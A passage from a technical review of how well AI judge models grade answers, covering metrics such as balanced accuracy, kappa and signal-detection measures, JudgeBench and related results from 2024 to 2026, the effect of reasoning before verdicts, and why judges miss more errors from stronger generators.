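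Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, give a real case of 1,000 responses, of which 83 broke a rule. Judge A caught 63 of the violations and wrongly flagged 133 acceptable responses. Judge B caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. B has the higher accuracy, 90% against 85%, and A has the higher balanced accuracy, 81% against 75%. Collot and colleagues prefer A because they want to compare how often different models break the rule. For that purpose the key quantity is Youden's J, which is TPR + TNR − 1 and ranks judges exactly as balanced accuracy does. If the true violation rates of two models differ by $\Delta x$, the judge will on average report a difference of

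$$\Delta y = J \cdot \Delta x$$

so A preserves 61% of a real difference and B only 49%. Someone who simply wanted the fewest mistakes would choose B, with 105 mistakes to A's 153. But accepting every response would make only 83, which shows how little accuracy means when one kind of answer is rare.

Collot and colleagues simulated a tester choosing among three judges. Choosing by balanced accuracy identified the judge that best ranked the models in 75% of simulations, compared with 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1. In pairwise tests, every pair contains one right and one wrong answer, so the classes are already balanced and plain accuracy is enough.

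Balanced accuracy doesn't measure precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, which matters to users. Precision depends on the mix of correct and incorrect answers being judged. Take a judge with a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 70%. If half of the answers it sees are correct, then 75% of those it accepts are correct. If only a tenth are correct, as may happen on hard questions, the figure is 25%. The judge's balanced accuracy is 80% in both cases.

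### Cohen's kappa

Where no answer key exists, testers often compare the judge with a human and report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both graders accepted and rejected at random, each at their own overall rates. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, a model and a human checked 120 explanations written by judges. Both accepted 42, both rejected 68, and the model rejected the other 10 while the human accepted them. Observed agreement is 110/120, or 0.917. The model rejected 65% of the explanations and the human 57%, so by chance they would both reject 37% and both accept 15%, which makes $p_e = 0.52$. Kappa is then 0.83. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) reports an average kappa of 0.80 between human annotators on its own material.

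The model was too strict in all ten disagreements, which the kappa of 0.83 doesn't show. That figure is also probably too high, since the human could see the model's labels. Kappa also depends on the mix of answers. A judge with a TPR and a TNR of 90% has a kappa of 0.80 against the truth when half of the answers are correct, but only 0.43 when 95% are. Collot and colleagues conclude that kappa is the wrong measure when the truth is known. It makes more sense for essays and advice, where a judge can only be compared with another grader.

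### Leniency and discernment

If a judge starts accepting more wrong answers, it may have become worse at telling them apart, or it may simply accept more of everything. Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that each answer gives the judge some amount of evidence of correctness, and that the judge accepts the answer when the evidence exceeds a threshold. Correct answers give more evidence on average, but the two distributions overlap. As *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) explains, the sensitivity or discriminability $d'$ is the distance between the distributions in units of their spread, and the criterion $c$ is the position of the threshold relative to their midpoint. In terms of a judge's error rates,

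$$d' = z(\text{TNR}) - z(1 - \text{TPR})$$

$$c = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(\text{TNR}) + z(1 - \text{TPR})\big]$$

where $z$ converts a share into standard deviations of the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A judge with $d' = 0$ cannot distinguish right from wrong at all. A positive $c$ means a strict judge and a negative $c$ a lenient one.

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how 14 judges of answers about images react when an answer comes with a plausible explanation. On average, the judges rejected fewer wrong answers (the true negative rate, or TNR, fell from 42.4% to 29.7%), but they also rejected fewer correct ones (12.6%, down from 23.3%). The drop in TNR therefore doesn't by itself show that the judges became much worse at telling wrong answers from correct ones.

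| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| $z(\text{TNR})$ | −0.192 | −0.533 |
| $z(1 - \text{TPR})$ | −0.729 | −1.146 |
| Discriminability $d'$ | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Criterion $c$ | −0.46 | −0.84 |
| Balanced accuracy | 59.6% | 58.6% |

The judges became much more lenient and hardly more discerning. Because $z$ is nonlinear, it is better to calculate $d'$ and $c$ for each judge before averaging. When Cai and colleagues did this, $c$ fell by 0.39 (95% interval 0.29 to 0.50), while $d'$ rose by 0.04 (−0.16 to +0.26), an interval that includes no change. Balanced accuracy changed by one point, so it would have hidden almost all of the shift in leniency.

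Pairwise accuracy would also hide it. If a judge compares the evidence for two answers and picks the stronger, the threshold has no effect, and the theory predicts an accuracy of $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the inverse of $z$. This gives 65% before the change and 67% after. A tester who plans to use a judge pointwise should therefore test it that way.

If a judge gives numerical scores, the tester can correct leniency by raising the pass mark, but no pass mark will help much when $d'$ is close to 0. The formulas assume that both distributions are normal with equal spread, and they give no finite result when a rate is exactly 0 or 100%.

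### Sampling error

A score from a few hundred pairs is an estimate. For a share $p$ measured on $n$ pairs, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$\pm 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Tan and colleagues report a score of 56.6% for GPT-4o on JudgeBench's 350 pairs. The margin of error is 5.2 points either way, so the data are consistent with a true score of about 51% to 62%. Halving that margin would take four times as many pairs. On the 42 coding pairs alone, the margin for a score near 50% is 15 points. Judging each pair in both orders doesn't double the sample, because both verdicts are about the same two answers.

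Tan and colleagues tested whether the size of the set mattered by expanding their knowledge questions from 154 pairs to 770. Six judges ranked in the same order on both sets, though GPT-4o's score fell from 50.6% to 46.5%. The stable order was partly luck, because Llama 3.1 70B had placed second on the smaller set by only one pair over GPT-4o.

When two judges see the same pairs, only the pairs that exactly one of them gets right can show which is better. Suppose that, out of 350 pairs, only the first judge is right on 30 and only the second is right on 18. Their scores differ by 3.4 points, but a fair coin tossed 48 times would give a split at least this uneven about 11% of the time. This is McNemar's test, which Brocai and Becker use to compare their judges' consistency. These margins don't account for errors in the labels or for the choice of generator and prompt.

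### One score or eight

*Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, from October 2026, argues that one overall score hides too much, and replaces it with accuracy under eight conditions.

| Condition | What the judge faces |
|---|---|
| Factual sensitivity | A rival with one made-up fact |
| Logical sensitivity | A rival with one logical relation reversed |
| Overclaim | A rival that turns a qualified statement into an absolute one |
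| Omission | A rival that leaves out one essential condition, such as an exception to a rule |
| Style robustness | The same pair in plain and in more formal wording |
| Length robustness | The same pair before and after padding the rival to twice its length |
| Position robustness | The same pair in both orders |
| Rationale quality | A check on whether the explanation for a right verdict names the actual error |

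To measure all eight on the same questions, Li, Liu and colleagues, who wrote the paper, built 2,092 pairs from public questions in medicine, law, mathematics, science, logic and general knowledge. GPT-4o wrote the rival answers, 523 for each of the four types of error. The scores for the four error types are averaged over both answer orders, so guessing gives 50%. The three robustness scores are strict, so a judge that scores 70% on factual sensitivity and 60% on position robustness is not necessarily worse at the second.

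The seven judges ranged from GPT-4o-mini to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all older than today's leading models. They mostly scored above 90%, which left little room for differences, so the researchers also report results on the two hard subsets from the previous section: the 245 pairs selected by judges' errors and the 139 constructed without using those errors. GPT-4o-mini's factual sensitivity was 67% on the full set but 12.5% on the 245 pairs, which its own mistakes had helped to select. The researchers selected those pairs using only verdicts with the correct answer first, so they missed pairs that a judge got wrong only when the correct answer came second.

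Rankings do change between conditions, and most of all for omissions:

| Judge | Made-up fact, full set | Omission, full set | Omission, 139 constructed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 86% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94% | 93% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 92% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 94% | 38% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 95% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 94% | 37% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67% | 95% | 52% |

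On the full set, the judges rank in almost the reverse order on omissions as on made-up facts, with a rank correlation of −0.86. With 523 pairs per column, the gap between Sonnet's 86% and GPT-4o-mini's 95% is too large to be sampling error. Perhaps the stronger judges look harder for false statements, and an answer that leaves out an exception may not contain one. The last column is weaker evidence because only 30 of the 139 pairs concern omissions. The two highest-scoring judges in that column do about as well as guessing, so they may not have noticed the omissions at all, while the others tended to pick the rival.

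The eight conditions give about three distinct rankings of the judges, as far as seven judges can show. The judges rank in nearly the same order on factual sensitivity, length robustness, position robustness and rationale quality, with correlations from 0.83 to 0.96. Omission and style each give a different order.

Scores depend heavily on who writes the rivals. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote 200 of them, the judges' accuracy fell by an average of 18 points, even though GPT-4o had rated the new rivals as equally subtle. The judges' ranking stayed almost the same for made-up facts, reversed logic, overclaims and position. It changed considerably for omissions, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 still came last, now on rivals it had written.

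## How often judges pick the correct answer

In 2024, GPT-4o picked the correct answer in little more than half of JudgeBench's pairs, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did so in 75%. By 2026 the best judges scored above 90%. Much of the gain comes from models that reason before they give a verdict, so it is largest on problems a judge can solve itself. Scores on long documents are lower, and there is little evidence that newer judges assess open-ended writing better than older ones.

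### JudgeBench from 2024 to 2026

Tan and colleagues report strict scores. For newer judges, *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) reports the average accuracy over both orders and the share of contradictory verdicts. These two figures give an approximate strict score, so both sets of results fit in one table.

| Judge | Year | Strict score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 2024 | 50.9% |
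| GPT-4o, solve-first prompt | 2024 | 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solve-first prompt | 2024 | 64.3% |
| o1-preview, solve-first prompt | 2024 | 75.4% |
| o3-mini at high effort, solve-first prompt | 2025 | 80.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, no reasoning | 2026 | about 55% |
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 2026 | about 80% |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 2026 | about 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning | 2026 | about 93% |

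Tan and colleagues describe GPT-4o's 50.9% as no better than random guessing. A judge with a consistent but arbitrary preference would score about that, and a coin flip would not, but the result is poor either way. Haiku 5.5 does about as well as GPT-4o did two years earlier, so a recent release alone doesn't make a model a good judge. Haiku 5.5 is small and cheap, though, and had to answer without reasoning.

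Most of the judges fine-tuned for the job did far worse. PandaLM scored 13.1%, the three JudgeLM models 25 to 36%, AutoJ 36.6% and the Prometheus 2 models 35 to 40%. Tan and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few difficult examples to improve the judges' reasoning. Skywork's two judges were the exception, scoring 53.4% and 57.4%, up from 40.9% and 52.3% for the Llama models they were built on.

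Five reward models scored between 59% and 64%, and the best of them matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 64.3%. The tie makes that reward model look better than it should, because Claude's test was harder. The reward model scores each answer separately, so the order of the answers can't affect its choice and guessing would give 50%, while Claude had to be right twice, once in each order. Four of the five reward models scored exactly 50% on the coding pairs.

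*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 judges on the same 350 JudgeBench pairs in September 2026, counting one verdict per pair. GPT-4.1, from 2025, scored 71.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 87.4%, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.2 both scored 88.9%, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both scored 93.1%. The margin of error at 93.1% is 2.7 points either way, so JudgeBench can no longer rank the leading judges. It still clearly separates them from cheaper models and from judges that don't reason.

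### Which other tests still separate strong judges

The first RewardBench, a collection of preference pairs on chat, safety and reasoning, is no longer useful for choosing a judge. GPT-4.1 and GPT-6 are 21 points apart on JudgeBench, but Li and colleagues found them only 1.6 points apart on RewardBench, at 90.9% and 92.5%. Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, beat GPT-6 on RewardBench with 94.0% but scored 71.1% on JudgeBench.

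Subramanian ran the same four judges on several other tests:

| Test | Chance | Haiku 5.5, no reasoning | GPT-5.6, no reasoning | GPT-5.6, reasoning | Opus 5.5, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench (350 pairs) | 50% | 70.1% | 84.4% | 93.1% | 94.7% |
| LLMBar (419 pairs) | 50% | 74.2% | 87.8% | 89.6% | 91.4% |
| RewardBench 2 (300 questions, best of 4 answers) | 25% | 76.2% | 82.7% | 87.8% | 88.5% |
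| PPE (180 questions, best of 16 answers) | 41% | 75.7% | 74.4% | 91.2% | 94.6% |
| LongRewardBench (243 pairs) | 50% | 73.0% | 81.3% | 82.7% | 71.8% |

Judges have little room to improve on LLMBar, since human experts agreed with each other on 94% of its pairs. They have more room on RewardBench 2, mostly on questions about following precise instructions. Opus 5.5 was right on 81% of these and GPT-5.6 without reasoning on 62%, compared with 94% and 93% on factual questions. Li and colleagues found that GPT-6 was right on only 75% of RewardBench 2 questions, but they used just 100 questions and may have drawn a different mix of categories.

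LongRewardBench, where the material runs from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens, is the only test in the table on which the two reasoning judges' scores are far apart. Their order is also reversed, with GPT-5.6 11 points ahead of Opus 5.5. Reasoning hardly helped GPT-5.6 here, perhaps because the difficulty is finding the relevant passage, and thinking longer about the wrong one doesn't help.

Judges of computer-using agents also fall short of perfect accuracy. On *OSReward* (2026), a test for such judges, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest accuracy at 89.7%, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 just behind. The judges' scores span twenty points, and a different judge has the highest balanced accuracy. In Subramanian's test on 292 runs by web agents, Opus 5.5 recognized only 54% of the successful runs, although 89% of the runs it judged successful had succeeded. No judge was good at spotting unintended side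 effects. The best F1 score among the four language models was 0.34, though only 19 runs had side effects.

### What reasoning before the verdict adds

Reasoning judges are often also newer and larger, so comparing them with older judges doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, ran the same models in two modes. Three Qwen 3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, judged RewardBench pairs in both orders. With the same prompt, they either gave a verdict directly or reasoned first. The researchers also tried to improve the direct verdicts in other ways. These are the results for the largest model, averaged over RewardBench's four categories:

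| Method | Accuracy | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 79.1% | 1.0× |
| Three direct verdicts combined | 80.0% | 3.0× |
| Seven solved examples in the prompt | 83.6% | 8.2× |
| A rubric for the category | 84.0% | 1.3× |
| A reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.3% | 1.4× |
| Reasoning first | 89.7% | 1.8× |

Reasoning added 10.5 points for less than twice the compute. The paper mainly compares this with solved examples, the alternative that uses the most compute. Reasoning has a smaller advantage over the rubric and the reference answer, though the 1.4× figure can't include the compute Claude used to write the reference.

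The gain from reasoning varied widely by category. On ordinary chat, where direct verdicts were already 95% accurate, reasoning added one point. It added 19 points on the harder chat pairs and 19 on the mathematics and coding pairs. On safety, it added 3.5 points, while the rubric added 11. Jayarao and colleagues think the rubric helped more because safety judgments apply a policy, which the rubric states. The smallest model stayed below 50% on safety and on the hard chat pairs, with or without reasoning.

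Reasoning also adds more waiting time than its compute suggests, because a model reads its prompt in parallel but writes its reasoning one token at a time. Subramanian tested a newer model of the same size, Qwen3.5-4B, on a laptop. Reasoning raised its JudgeBench accuracy from 66% to 84%, level with GPT-5.6 without reasoning, but a typical verdict took almost two minutes. For GPT-5.6, reasoning raised the price of 1,000 JudgeBench verdicts from $3.29 to $6.76 and cut the error rate from 15.6% to 6.6%. On LLMBar, the price rose from $1.00 to $1.80 and the error rate fell only from 12.6% to 9.9%.

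Reasoning makes verdicts worse in some conditions. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested whether small judges, with up to 14 billion parameters, could tell if a student model's answer was correct when given the reference answer. Thirteen of them did this with limits of both 10 and 8,192 tokens. On mathematics, eight of the 13 did better with 10 tokens. A judge that has the reference answer only has to compare two results, and a long chain of reasoning gives it more chances to switch from the right verdict to the wrong one. On general tasks, eight of the 13 did better with the longer limit. Qwen3-4B went from 71% to 95% on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to.

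Li and colleagues distinguish between verdicts that a judge can read off the text and verdicts that it has to derive. They compared GPT-6 with Jev, a commercial "decision model" that returns a probability for each option and writes no text. The two scored within about two points of each other on chat quality, refusals and whether supplied evidence supports an answer. Jev trailed by 7 points on expert knowledge, 13 on code, 14 on mathematics and 28 on logic puzzles. The gap on code depended on the kind of error. Both judges chose correctly in 99 to 100% of RewardBench's code-repair pairs, where the bug is visible in the text, but Jev was 21 points behind on contest problems, where the judge must trace what the program does. Jev and GPT-6 differ in more than reasoning, but the pattern fits the results for Qwen.

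### Results by domain

Scores in JudgeBench's four domains show which weaknesses the newer judges have overcome. The first two columns use strict scoring and the last two combine both answer orders, so small differences between the two pairs of columns mean little.

| Domain | Pairs | GPT-4o | o3-mini, high effort | GPT-5.6, no reasoning | Opus 5.5, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 154 | 51% | 68% | 84% | 94% |
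| Reasoning | 98 | 54% | 90% | 77% | 96% |
| Mathematics | 56 | 75% | 88% | 90% | 92% |
| Coding | 42 | 60% | 100% | 96% | 98% |

The two middle judges have opposite weaknesses. o3-mini, a small reasoning model, was strong on logic puzzles and weak on knowledge. Increasing its reasoning effort from low to high raised its reasoning score from 69% to 90% but its knowledge score only from 63% to 68%, probably because more reasoning can't supply facts the model never learned. GPT-5.6 without reasoning is stronger on knowledge but does poorly on puzzles that take many steps.

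The near-perfect coding scores come from only 42 pairs, and scores were lower in a harder format. PPE includes 60 coding questions for which the judge must pick a correct program from 16 candidates. Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 each did so for 82% of the questions, and GPT-5.6 did so for 80% with reasoning and 85% without. A random pick would be correct 59% of the time. The differences between the judges are well within sampling error. On graduate-level science questions in the same test, Opus 5.5 picked a correct answer 94% of the time and Haiku 5.5 only 56%.

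### Does solving a problem help in judging it?

People often assume that checking an answer is easier than finding one. If this held for judge models, a weak model could supervise a stronger one. To test the assumption, Tan and colleagues had four models answer JudgeBench's questions and compared each model's accuracy as a solver with its strict score as a judge.

| Model | Overall: solver / judge | Mathematics: solver / judge | Coding: solver / judge |
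|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55% / 57% | 59% / 75% | 74% / 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65% / 64% | 61% / 66% | 88% / 64% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 58% / 57% | 63% / 70% | 67% / 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40% / 47% | 38% / 64% | 64% / 26% |

Overall, the models judged answers about as well as they solved the questions themselves. For all four, judging was easier than solving in mathematics and harder in coding. The two scores aren't fully comparable, because guessing earns 25% under strict scoring but only about 10% on an exam question with ten options. GPT-4o's solver score was also bound to land somewhere in the middle, since the test contains only questions that it had answered correctly in some attempts and incorrectly in others.

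Such a match could arise if a judge solves the question and picks the candidate that agrees with its own answer. It would pick the right candidate when its answer is correct, and the rival when it makes the same mistake as the rival. If those were the only cases, its accuracy as a judge would equal its accuracy as a solver. But sometimes its answer will agree with neither candidate, from which the judge can infer that it has made a mistake and should try again. This second chance may be why judging was easier in mathematics, where the answers are usually numbers. It is of little use in coding, because two correct programs rarely look alike, so the judge has to trace the candidates' code whether or not it can write its own.

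A later study seems to contradict the match. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, presented at the EMNLP conference, tested 11 models on 21 tasks with pointwise judging. Across models, better solvers were again better judges. The researchers then asked whether a given model judges better on the particular questions that it can solve. For each question, let $G$ record whether the judge solves it, $J$ whether its verdict is right, and $A$ whether the answer under judgment is correct. Easy questions raise both $G$ and $A$, and these judges are better at recognizing correct answers than wrong ones, so $G$ and $J$ would rise together even if solving didn't help. The partial correlation removes this effect:

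$$r_{GJ|A} = \frac{r_{GJ} - r_{GA}\,r_{JA}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{GA}^2)(1-r_{JA}^2)}}$$

It was below 0.3 in 25 of the 33 model and dataset combinations the paper reports in detail, and never above 0.5. Lin and colleagues conclude that the ability to judge is largely independent of the ability to solve.

That conclusion is too strong for the data it is based on. A correlation between two yes-or-no variables can look small even when the practical difference is large. For Llama 3.1 405B on college-level exam questions, the correlation was only 0.28. But when judging wrong answers, the model scored 0.60 out of 1 on questions it could solve and 0.31 on questions it couldn't. When judging correct answers, it scored 0.96 and 0.74. The model judged much better when it could solve the question, but it still accepted many wrong answers to those questions.

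Leniency explains part of this. All 11 judges called too many answers correct, by 11 to 22 percentage points on average. Even on exam questions they could solve, they scored 0.90 to 0.97 on correct answers and only 0.46 to 0.75 on wrong ones. Leniency doesn't affect pairwise verdicts, which may be one reason judging and solving matched more closely on JudgeBench. The judges in both studies date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may use what they know more consistently.

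Checking an answer is therefore easier than solving the problem only when something shortens the check, such as a visible bug, a reference answer, or a style that a model can recognize but not imitate, as in the experiment with period writing. A judge that has to derive the result again gains little from seeing a candidate answer, and a plausible one may even mislead it.

### Where the evidence is thin

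Nearly all of these scores come from questions with a checkable answer. Open-ended work is usually judged against human ratings, and on that measure the judges are hard to tell apart. On 300 answers that people had rated for helpfulness, Subramanian found that Haiku 5.5, GPT-5.6 and Opus 5.5 all had rank correlations of 0.43 to 0.44 with the human ratings. The ratings are noisy, but that can't fully explain the result, since six decision models did slightly better, with correlations of up to 0.50. On human votes from MT-Bench, GPT-5.6 without reasoning and Haiku 5.5 both agreed with people 83% of the time. GPT-4 had reached 85% in 2023 on a somewhat different selection of votes.

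Accuracy on checkable questions may also be a poor guide to how well a model judges open-ended ones. Phi-4 was the best of the small judges in *SLMJury* at deciding whether answers were correct, with 89.6% accuracy, but it came ninth when the judges scored conversations for quality. Phi-4-Reasoning, which came first on conversations, was slightly less accurate than Phi-4 on correctness. However, the reference scores for the conversations came from two larger models, so the ranking measures agreement with those models, not with people.

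Li and colleagues asked three judges whether each of 200 long factual answers contained made-up information, without giving them a source to check against. GPT-5.4 agreed with the human labels 56% of the time, GPT-4.1 mini 54% and Jev 53.5%, where guessing would give 50%. Their average stated confidence was between 91% and 96%. In a separate test on summaries, where the judges could see the source document, all three reached about 70%. The researchers didn't run GPT-6 or any other leading model on these texts. Errors in the labels may partly explain the low scores. A human reviewer examined 26 short answers from the same dataset that both Jev and GPT-6 had apparently misjudged, and found that the evidence didn't support the label in 24 of them.

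## Why wrong answers from stronger models are harder to reject

Some judges now score above 90% on JudgeBench when comparing answers that GPT-4o wrote in 2024. In practice, judges usually evaluate answers from newer models, and several experiments have found that judges miss more errors when stronger models make them. A high score on the older answers may therefore overstate how well a judge handles current ones.

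An early sign of this came from the 270 pairs that Tan and colleagues built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. Claude scored 19.5 points lower on these pairs than on the original JudgeBench, while GPT-4o scored only 2.7 points lower, which is within sampling error. The new pairs came from a different and probably stronger model, and they also meant that Claude was now judging its own answers and GPT-4o no longer was. If judging its own answers lowers each model's score by the same amount, the two drops imply that this handicap was about 8 points and that Claude's pairs were about 11 points harder for any judge. The scores are noisy and the assumption may be wrong, but the calculation shows how GPT-4o's score could barely change on harder pairs, since it had also lost its handicap.

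### When only the weaker model is right

Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From Calculation to Adjudication*, used eight open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters as both generators and judges. The models wrote step-by-step solutions to problems from three mathematics datasets: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), AQUA-RAT (multiple-choice questions) and the two hardest levels of MATH (competition problems). Each judge then saw the answers from every pair of generators in both orders and chose one of four verdicts (both answers are right, both are wrong, only the first is right, or only the second is right), so random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

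The four largest judges recognized two right answers more than 95% of the time and did worst when both were wrong. Where exactly one answer was right, Llama 3.1 70B gave the correct verdict on 78% of GSM8K pairs, 66% of AQUA-RAT pairs and 72% of MATH pairs. These averages hide a very wide spread. For each pairing, the researchers took the share of the dataset solved by the generator that was right and subtracted the share solved by the generator that was wrong. This ability gap explained more than 78% of the variance in the judges' accuracy ($r^2 > 0.78$). Here are some of the results for Llama 3.1 70B as the judge:

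| Right answer from | Wrong answer from | Dataset | Ability gap (points) | Correct verdicts | Number of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Gemma 2 2B | MATH | +57 | 94.6% | 1,655 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Qwen 2.5 7B | AQUA-RAT | +8 | 62.5% | 64 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Qwen 2.5 72B | MATH | 0 | 49.5% | 206 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B | AQUA-RAT | −7 | 42.3% | 26 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 70B | MATH | −40 | 14.5% | 62 |
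| Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 14B | GSM8K | −56 | 15.0% | 20 |

When the weaker generator was right, judge accuracy often fell below 20%, which is worse than guessing. Some of these subsets are tiny. The counts must include both answer orders, because one count, 1,655, exceeds the study's 1,516 MATH problems, so a subset of 20 verdicts covers only about 10 questions. An incorrect verdict also isn't always a vote for the stronger model's answer, since the judge could have called both answers right.

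Stephan and colleagues suspected that the judges were responding to how the stronger models write. They trained simple classifiers to predict the verdicts from either the words in the two answers or only the sequence of parts of speech, and the classifiers were right about 70 to 75% of the time. Their conclusion that the judges largely ignore the reasoning is too strong. The four judges in this test said "both correct" in 50 to 55% of cases, so a classifier that always predicted this verdict would be right about half the time. The words in a solution also show what kind of problem it solves, and easy problems get more "both correct" verdicts. Even a perfect judge's verdicts would be somewhat predictable from style if better models write differently from worse ones. Isolating the effect of style requires experiments that vary style while keeping the generator the same.

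### Fifteen generators and fifteen judges

Zhou and colleagues studied the same problem pointwise and on a larger scale. Fifteen models answered 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 reasoning problems 64 times each, and then judged samples of one another's answers. On mathematics, the judge Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. The share of wrong answers rejected (TNR) fell in much the same way as generators got stronger for nearly every judge and in all three domains. The share of correct answers accepted (TPR) was mostly above 0.7 and rose slightly with the generator's ability.

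Strong generators make mistakes mainly on hard problems, while weak ones also make them on easy problems, so a simple comparison of error rates would be unfair. The researchers therefore calculated the TNR only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once in its 64 attempts. They drew one wrong answer per problem from each generator, repeated the draw eight times and averaged the results. Every generator contributed wrong answers to the same problems in the same proportions, so the difficulty of the problems can't explain the fall in TNR. A separate analysis also found no consistent relation between TNR and difficulty, although judges recognized correct answers more often on easier problems.

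This design doesn't protect against mistakes in the answer key. When the key is wrong, a strong model's "wrong" answer is often right, and the judge should accept it. But bad keys can't plausibly explain the whole drop in TNR. If the judge accepts 95% of right answers and would otherwise reject 68% of wrong ones, about 80% of Qwen3-32B's supposed errors would have to be correct for the TNR to fall to 0.17. Shared model family may also contribute to this contrast, since a Qwen judge was more lenient toward a Qwen generator than toward a Llama one. It can't be the main cause, because judges from other families showed the same pattern.

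According to Zhou and colleagues, wrong answers from weaker models are easier to reject because they have visible faults. They contradict themselves, contain arithmetic slips or stop without a final answer, so a judge can reject them without knowing the right answer. A strong model is more likely to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. When GPT-4.1-mini checked 98,782 wrong solutions for visible faults, it found them in a smaller share of the solutions from stronger models. GPT-4.1-mini may overlook faults in well-written solutions, just as the judges do, though this is less of a concern for missing final answers than for subtle contradictions.

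Strong models may also correct their own easy errors. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, searched solutions for phrases such as "let me check". These appeared in 96% of the solutions from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek's reasoning models, but in only 1 to 2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Such a phrase doesn't prove that the model checked its work. But if the model did, any remaining mistakes are ones its check missed, and another model's check may well miss them too.

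The judges Zhou and colleagues tested are all much weaker than today's best, so the exact figures won't carry over to them. Wrong answers from stronger models were still harder to reject for two judges that reasoned at length before each verdict, although their true negative rate (TNR) didn't seem to fall as far. The pattern also persisted when the researchers added a much larger judge, Qwen3-235B, and when they changed the prompt.

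### What this does to a filter

Suppose that a judge filters a generator's answers and the user gets one of those it accepts. If the generator is right with frequency $a$, the share of accepted answers that are right is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{a \cdot \text{TPR}}{a \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-a)(1-\text{TNR})}$$

Lu and colleagues call the difference between this precision and $a$ the "verifier gain". They tested it on 144 generator-judge pairs, sampling up to ten answers until the judge accepted one. The actual improvement followed the formula more closely as they allowed more attempts.

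To see what the fall in TNR costs, take a TPR of 0.95 and combine Zhou and colleagues' two TNR figures with one generator that is right half the time and another that is right 90% of the time:

| Generator right | TNR | Right among accepted answers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.68 | 75% | 25 points |
| 90% | 0.17 | 91% | 1 point |
| 90% | 0.68 | 96% | 6 points |

The last row is hypothetical and separates two causes of the small gain. A generator that is already right 90% of the time would gain only 6 points of accuracy among accepted answers even with a TNR of 0.68. The lower TNR removes 5 of those points, leaving about 9 in 100 accepted answers wrong instead of 4. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by TPR/(1 − TNR), which is about 3 for the weaker generator and 1.14 for the stronger one, so the judge's approval is hardly evidence that the stronger generator's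 answer is right.

Zhou and colleagues found that, on 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, filtering answers with GPT-4o narrowed the gap between Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B from 10.3 points to 2.5. But for strong generators, filtering added at most 10 points, and GPT-4o was little better as a judge than Qwen2.5-7B.

### Bias, a sensible guess or harder questions

Stephan and colleagues infer that judges are biased toward better models. Favoring the answer that looks like a better model's work is a reasonable guess when a judge is unsure. On MATH, Gemma 2 2B was right and Llama 3.1 70B wrong on about 31 questions. Llama's accuracy was 40 points higher, so Llama must have been right and Gemma wrong on roughly 640. A judge that always backed Llama would be right on 95% of these disagreements but score zero on the 31 questions where Gemma was right. A judge can therefore score very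 low on such a subset and still usually be right.

This defense doesn't help someone who already knows which model is better, because they could use that model every time and need a judge only to find the questions where the weaker model's answer is better. Stephan and colleagues compared a judge's picks from two models' answers with the better model's answers alone. The picks were more accurate by an average of 0.3 points with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge and 0.9 points with Qwen 2.5 14B. Having the judge model answer the question too and taking a majority vote of the three answers worked at least as well on average.

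The questions that a weak model gets right and a strong one gets wrong may also be unusual. They tend to be trick questions, questions with a wrong answer key, or questions where the weak model got lucky. Gemma 2 2B scored 27% on AQUA-RAT, where guessing among five options gives 20%, so most of its right answers there were probably lucky. A judge could reasonably reject a lucky answer after reading the reasoning behind it, but the study would count that verdict as an error. The study doesn't control for any of this, so its correlation probably overstates the judges' weakness.

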